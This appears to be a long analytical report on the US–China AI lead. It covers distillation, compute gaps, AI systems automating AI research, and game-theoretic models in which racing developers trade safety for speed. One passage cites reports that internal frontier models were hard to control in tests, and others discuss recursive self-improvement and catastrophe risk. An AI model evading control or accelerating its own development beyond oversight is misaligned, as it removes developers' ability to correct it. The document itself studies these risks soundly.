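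### Distillation

In distillation, the follower collects a stronger model's answers to many problems and trains its own model to reproduce them. The original technique also trains the follower's model on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models seldom reveal these probabilities, but a model can still learn a great deal from the text alone.

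The saving is largest on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to produce one good training example. If a stronger model usually solves the problem on the first try, the follower can get the same example by paying for one answer.

DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1 by training several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on about 800,000 examples from R1, or around 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

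| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest Qwen model is much smaller than its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. The largest Qwen model kept about 90 percent of R1's score on AIME. The smallest did well on MATH, where the questions are easier, but scored almost two thirds lower than R1 on AIME. Its result on GPQA is worse than it looks, since each question has four answers to choose from and guessing would give 25 percent.

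Epoch AI found that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary ones to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. This gap suggests that distilled models gain particular skills much more easily than general ability. Evidence on broader ability points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements explain part of that result.

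A student model can miss some of its teacher's abilities, as OpenAI's own small models show. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, but GPT-5 leads by more than four points on the Capabilities Index, or almost four months of recent progress. The mini models are also noticeably worse at recalling facts.

How much Chinese developers depend on distillation is disputed. Anthropic accused MiniMax of using at least 10 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. In September 2026, a joint advisory by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models, and described distillation as the core of their strategy.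 It also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports.

The advisory is weak evidence about the original R1. It lists a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3, but most of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek can only have used them for later versions. The list does not include o1, the model that R1 resembled most.

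The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released 37 days after Fable 5 came out. If the accusation is true, a follower can benefit from a leader's new model within about five weeks, far sooner than it could finish a large training run of its own.

Unlike invention and copying, distillation clearly helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. But the student model still needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks, and a leader can keep its best model private. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

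### Why cheaper capability does not remove the lead

Methods and chips improve for everyone, and it is easy to assume that this must help the smaller developer catch up. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two consequences. If a developer invests i dollars in training compute, its model reaches performance

p = f(i)

where f describes the efficiency of the chips and methods of the day. As f improves, reaching a given p takes less money, so more developers can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. At the same time a given i buys a higher p, which is the performance effect. The developer with the most money gets the highest p, and is the first to find out what a model at that level can do.

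Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion on each model and a follower $100 million, and that efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year, roughly the combined pace of hardware and methods in the *Meek Models* calculation. The follower can train the leader's present model after

12 × ln(10) / ln(3.9) ≈ 20 months

By then the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The follower now has what the leader had at the start, but is still 20 months behind.

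The table of training compute shows both effects. With a fifth of GPT-4's compute, the updated R1 scored 16 points higher, a result that no amount of money could have bought two years earlier. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the same score three months before the updated R1, and OpenAI's o3 had already scored five points higher.

Pilz and colleagues describe conditions that narrow or widen a leader's advantage. Followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. A small edge is worth much more in trading or litigation. They also assume that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. Leaders that keep their methods secret, or raise their spending faster than others, will pull further ahead, while a leader that releases its parameters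 gives its capability to people who could never have paid for the training.

### The lag in 2026

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Capabilities Index has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average and by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months of progress, so the lag in months was probably shorter because the frontier had jumped recently.

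If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, a tenfold gap should produce a lag of about 11 months, which is longer than seven months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about fourfold, and a four-month lag to a little over twofold. The followers therefore have an extra factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 that their known compute doesn't account for. This fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation, but efficient methods or uncounted chips could also explain it.

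Results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, show how much the lag depends on the test. By Moonshot's own figures, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the 35 included no tests of hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. The lag was about 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis' index, which weights coding and agents heavily, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate for the Capabilities Index.

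Both figures count back from July to the date when the frontier was at Kimi K3's level. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese models would need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026, the strongest model already announced. The estimate was about 8.6 months, or late December, on Moonshot's own trend and 11 months on the trend for China as a whole. This forward lag is longer because Mythos was a large jump and the Chinese trend was less steep than the American one.

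Newspapers have given more publicity to a much smaller gap of 2.7 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web gives the ratings behind the 2.7 percent figure, 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model, on a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. The percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The 39-point difference means voters would prefer Claude about 56 percent of the time, the same margin as between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. People asking everyday questions can find two models almost equally good even when one is months ahead on difficult work.

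More recent estimates are close to the earlier ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. In November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimated the overall lead at six to nine months.

### The size of the compute gap

Wang also puts US compute at about seven times China's. That agrees with customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which show that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one.

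These are national totals, and Chinese developers also use chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. This is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Their disadvantage may therefore be smaller than sevenfold, though it is much larger for start-ups such as MiniMax.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China will probably grow. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company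 per year.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Washington stopped chip smuggling, offshore access and distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Those policies would benefit Anthropic by weakening its competitors. The lower figure is believable. Without distillation, the elevenfold compute gap Anthropic expects under tighter controls gives a lead of about a year, by the same arithmetic as before. For the lead to reach 24 months, the followers' effective compute could grow only 3.3-fold a year. Better methods alone would multiply it by 2.8 a year, so China's stock of chips would have to grow by less than 20 percent a year. A lead that long would need some other cause, such as AI systems that speed up the leaders' research.

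Extra compute is useful even when the models are equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that total compute was the more important American advantage. The prediction was wrong as measured by the Capabilities Index, but the argument is sound. A country with nine times the chips can run nine times as many copies of the same model as programmers, researchers or soldiers' assistants. The number of months by which one country's models lag another's doesn't measure this advantage.

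### Prices, revenue and monopoly

Developers a few months behind the leader give customers a cheap alternative. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese open-weight models handle around 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. If all tasks cost the same, a business that moved those tasks to a Chinese model and kept the rest on American ones would save 60 percent. If the hardest quarter accounted for half the bill, it would save 40 percent. A leader can therefore charge a high price mainly for work that cheaper models cannot yet do, and for most of that work the advantage will last only months.

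Open weights let followers compete more strongly than their own chips would allow. A developer that releases its model's weights needs compute to train the model, but anyone with enough chips can run it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. An open-weight model therefore need not be held back by the kind of inference compute shortage that cost Anthropic sales in 2026, as long as some cloud company has spare chips.

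The leaders have still earned very well. China's six leading AI companies take in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic's revenue per megawatt has been several times the basic cost of the compute, which would be impossible if customers considered a seven-month-old model a good substitute. Many evidently don't, because a small difference in reliability can decide whether a long task succeeds.

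Open release also leaves the follower with less revenue to spend on compute. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model, the customer pays the cloud company, and the developer may get none of the money. The follower then holds prices down without earning what it needs to close the compute gap. This may be why Alibaba keeps its best models closed while releasing most of the others. If more Chinese developers do the same, businesses that cannot or will not buy directly from China will lose some of their cheapest options.

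A steady lag of months counts strongly against a near-monopoly in ordinary AI services, since customers can soon get a model as good as today's best from another developer. It also counts against the claim that rivals with less compute must fall ever further behind, because the Chinese lag has shown no clear upward trend since 2023. But no developer with a tenth of the compute has led the Capabilities Index since then, and the method that helps such developers most works only while a leader is ahead of them and selling access. These developers make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to overcharge, but only rivals with comparable compute have so far threatened to overtake either company.

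## AI that does AI research: whether a lead could compound

Developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed within months of them since 2023, but for most of that time people did nearly all the research. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments. A developer with more chips can run more agents, and a developer with a better model gets more work out of each chip. That work could produce a better model still, which would do more of the research. This feedback loop is the strongest reason to think that a future lead could last even though past ones did not.

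### A formula for research progress

Much of the debate uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, states it as

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress is the pace at which a developer finds better methods, such as a training technique that gets the same result with fewer chips. Labour is all the research work that people and AI systems do, from thinking of ideas to writing the code that tests them. Compute is the computing power available for those tests, not counting what the final training run uses. A developer needs both labour and compute, because finding a better method takes an idea and the computing power to test it. The exponents are rough guesses that add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace.

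If two developers have equally good researchers in equal numbers, and one has twice the compute, its research pace is 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times its rival's. If AI instead does all the research work at both, and both use the same fraction of their chips to run it, the developer with twice the compute has twice the labour as well as twice the experiments. Its pace is then 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times its rival's. The table shows the cases in between. OpenAI had 1.36 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and the leaders have roughly ten times as much as the smaller Chinese developers.

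| AI's share of research labour at the smaller developer | Pace advantage with 1.36× the compute | With 2× | With 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.15 | 1.37 | 2.8 |
| Half | 1.26 | 1.71 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 1.34 | 1.94 | 9.5 |
| All | 1.36 | 2.00 | 10 |

Most of the change comes early. When AI does half the work, a developer with ten times a rival's compute already moves seven times as fast.

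These numbers depend on four assumptions: both developers have equally capable models, many copies of a model can share out research without getting in each other's way, neither developer learns from the other, and extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the leader's model does twice as much research per chip, the leader's pace rises by a further factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. A leader with that model and twice the compute would move almost three times as fast as its rival.

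Even between developers with equal compute, faster research turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A three-month lead equals 3.5 points on the Capabilities Index when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and 7 points when it rises by 28.

The formula fits the past badly, though. It predicts that with no AI labour, a developer with ten times the compute would make discoveries 2.8 times as fast. A follower would then need a year to discover what the leader discovers in a little over four months, and would fall almost eight months further behind every year. The Chinese developers have not fallen behind that quickly. They have learned a great deal from the leaders, and new ideas may also be harder to find for whoever is in front. Automated research would have to outweigh both effects to widen the gap between developers.

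### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code.

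The 46 percent is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of OpenAI's research as a whole, and part of the rise could come from researchers learning what to delegate. But people tend to give a better agent harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. In its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

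OpenAI's use of agents shows how AI developers are turning compute into labour. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, well above the roughly $350,000 that a junior researcher earns there. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached up to $23,000 a day. List prices overstate what the chips cost OpenAI, but a developer with a tenth of the compute could hardly give its staff this much help.

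In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents and how they allocate compute. Anthropic's own figure for the first measure was 26 percent, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If that work used to take 26 percent of people's time and now takes none, Anthropic could do about 1.35 times (1/0.74) as much research with the same staff. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads the less important projects.

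Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and Greenblatt thought it was much lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, a speedup he estimated would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

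Claude's results are best when people have set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of compute, while two researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

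Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to go down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models for an alternative. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This suggests that a good researcher's judgement was still valuable in April.

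Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. Demis Hassabis had stopped running DeepMind in August, and its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

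The two statements are hard to reconcile. Much may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing AI's help with particular models rather than a faster overall trend. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements. It also counts somewhat against the expectation that automated research will favour whoever has the most chips, since Google owns the most.

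### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

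Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real work.

Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR could say when its conclusions relied on the removed evidence, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on the 80 percent figure.

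A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total pace to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain.
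2. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. After months of faster discovery, the easy ideas are gone, so the required increase today may be around tenfold.

A tenfold speedup here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

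Tadepalli thinks this chain overstates AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company also gives them K times the compute to test their extra ideas, and the pace rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Tripling the pace of discovery then takes only three times the labour, along with three times the compute. By this reasoning, AI accounts for 55 percent of the joint effect and compute for 45 percent. METR's 80 percent becomes 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for added compute, with the remaining 20 percent unexplained.

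METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The argument assumes that extra compute costs no more per chip than existing compute. If instead the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, AI's share of the credit returns to 80 percent.

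A rise that steep is possible for a company as short of chips as Anthropic was in 2026. Tadepalli also infers the increase in research compute from what a company ought to do. Anthropic's total compute spending was already growing fourfold a year, so that growth cannot explain why progress sped up. The extra research compute would have had to come from other uses, and public figures do not show whether it did. But if Tadepalli is right, a lead in compute matters more, because a rival with an equally good model but few chips would benefit much less from that model.

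The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have gained later from the same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning. Todd likewise considered, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, whether Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index.

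This explanation fits the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is less convincing for the months since, because METR had internal evidence that AI caused most of the speed-up in that period. After a one-time gain, Anthropic would move faster than before but would not keep accelerating, so the 2027 scores should help settle the question.

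Anthropic's formal threshold for such a speed-up is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

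### Models that stay inside the company

All public comparisons between developers leave out unreleased models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some at the two companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

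Unreleased models already affect the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate put Anthropic's acceleration at about 1.7, and that METR's figure of 1.9 includes more recent internal models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Outsiders can therefore infer little from OpenAI and Anthropic's tie on the Capabilities Index in November about which company has the better internal model.

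Holding a model back weakens distillation, because rivals can't train on the model's answers until they have access to it. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5 and released it 37 days after Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic had first used Fable 5 privately for six months, those 37 days would have started six months later. If a leader keeps each model to itself for h months and a rival needs d months after release to match it, the rival is h + d months behind. Chinese models lag by seven months on average, so if the leader also used each model privately for four months before release, the real lag would be eleven months, unless the Chinese developers held their models back too.

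The private months are also when automated research would help most. The leader can use its best model to develop the next one while everyone else, including its customers, uses an older model. If research runs twice as fast as before, the leader makes 22 months of progress at the old speed in eleven months. Rivals might not know how far behind they were, and would have less reason to change course.

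However, a company that stops releasing its best models has to pay for its chips with what it earns from older ones, and a competitor that does release its best models can take its customers. Selling access to new models raised Anthropic's annualised revenue about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Keeping a model private for a few months costs much less than never selling it, so a moderate hidden lead is more likely than a permanent one.

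### Conditions for a lead to compound

*Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out what would have to happen for a lead in AI to grow by itself. Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both faded as others imitated them and further gains became harder. The report models a leader and a follower, each with its own AI capabilities, use of AI in the economy, and computing infrastructure. It describes three ways in which the leader could pull away:

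- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the development of AI.
- In a development flywheel, widespread use of AI generates data that improve the models, which leads to wider use.
- In a hardware moat, income from AI pays for more compute, which improves the models and brings in more income. This can work even if the technology itself spreads fairly freely, as long as the leader builds faster than others can respond.

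The model ran with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A lead counted as decisive once the leader's income was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40 and 60 percent of the runs produced a decisive lead, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. Self-reinforcing AI research played a part in 96 percent of these. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs, about 2 percent, produced a decisive lead without it, nearly all of them through the hardware moat. The median time to a decisive lead was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though a few runs with an intelligence explosion took as little as three.

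The 40 to 60 percent figure is a share of the assumptions tried, so it is a poor guide to how likely such a lead is. The model also has only two sides, so it suits the United States and China better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which also compete with Google. Its most useful result is the comparison between mechanisms. OpenAI has pitched investors on something close to the hardware moat, which rarely produced a decisive lead in the simulations and failed to hold off Anthropic in 2026.

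Timing matters in the simulations too, where weak measures taken early did better than strong ones taken late. A policy that slowed the leader's research and limited its ability to expand prevented over 90 percent of the decisive leads that came from accumulated hardware and income, even when the follower waited to act until the income gap was fivefold. The same policy worked in only 12 percent of cases against an intelligence explosion.

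Greenblatt's formula gives a rough condition for research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each improvement in methods that doubles a model's efficiency also doubles the research labour it can supply per chip. Under the formula, this raises the pace of research by a factor of 1.46. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.46 times as much research as the last, progress continues at a constant speed. If it takes less, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. Nobody has measured this difficulty well enough to know whether AI research meets the condition.

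### Bottlenecks, leaks and departures

Speeding up part of a job helps only until the rest of it takes up most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90 percent took no time, the job would go only ten times as fast, because the remaining 10 percent would take as long as before. Anthropic already has this problem, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

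Greenblatt's formula has no such limit. With a thousand times the labour and no additional compute, it gives 45 times the pace, which is hard to believe because experiments would still take time to finish. A developer held back by the speed of its experiments gains little from more AI researchers, but this limit would hurt rivals with less compute at least as much. Anthropic expects that if AI ever takes over model development completely, the pace will depend on compute or the discovery of more efficient methods.

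METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the finding is. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That would require the acceleration itself to keep compounding, and a single doubling since 2025 is weak evidence that it will.

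Leaks are a more direct threat to a lead. If rivals learn a leader's methods after six months, the leader can never be more than six months ahead in methods, however quickly it finds them. Faster research makes those six months more valuable, but it also means each departing employee knows more that a rival would want. Anthropic's redactions suggest it takes the risk of leaks seriously.

Automation could eventually make secrets easier to keep. If AI agents run most experiments, fewer people need to know how the best model works, and rivals cannot hire the agents away. But anyone who stole the model would also get the agents that do the leader's research, and would need only the chips to run them.

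Staff movement and leaks help a trailing developer most when the gap in compute is small. If research were fully automated and the leader had the compute advantage that OpenAI had over Anthropic at the end of 2025, the leader would gain a little over three months on its rival each year, according to the formula. A few well-informed recruits could make up for that. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall almost eleven months further behind each year, and would have to learn nearly everything the leader discovers to keep the gap from growing.

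## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

If automated research ever lets a lead compound, being first will be worth far more than it has been, and every developer will have more reason to hurry. Theorists began modeling how such a prize affects safety long before anyone could measure the effect. Their models are simple and use largely invented numbers, so they forecast risk poorly. They are more useful for working out which features of a race push developers to take risks, and whether a comfortable lead would reduce that pressure.

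### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and makes one choice, a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is small, a weak team can easily make up for its lower capability by cutting safety.

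A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both choose the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. At a safety level of 0.8, the gain is 0.8ε and the cost 0.5ε, so both teams cut. They stop when the two are equal, at

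s = µ/(en)

With these numbers s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, always with µ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
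| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk everywhere. Extra teams also raise it in this table, but they can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The effect of information is more surprising. Teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. When everyone can see everyone, the strongest team always wins, and only its distance Δ from the second team matters:

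safety of the leader = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.2 and hostility is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to try. Doubling the lead would let the leader double its safety level. This is the simplest formal version of the argument that a lead allows a developer to be safer.

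### A race with a clock

The teams in that model choose once, and all the danger comes at the end of the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the danger builds up month by month. Three developers start with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months whatever they do, and more capable models speed up capability research.

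There are two sources of danger. One is having a model of a given capability in use, which adds risk every month. The other is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds risk with every step forward. Safety knowledge S reduces both:

monthly hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × pace) × e^(−S)

At the usual safety share of 5 percent, S rises by 0.086 a month. A year of safety research therefore cuts the hazard of any later model by about 64 percent.

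A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out all of them. If they survive, each keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a prize that makes up half the industry's final value. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and a one-year head start gives it 2.5 times a rival's odds.

Gan compares this race with a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone so as to maximise their joint payoff. Under the common rule, the only cost of another month's delay is that profits come later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent. A delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.0025. A developer in the race counts only a third of the hazard it causes and also loses some of its chance at the prize. It accepts the delay only if

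reduction in hazard > 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

A delay that lowered the hazard by 5 percent would be well worth it for the three together, but none of them would accept it alone.

| | Compute for capability research | Months to the finish | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
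| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three developers, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

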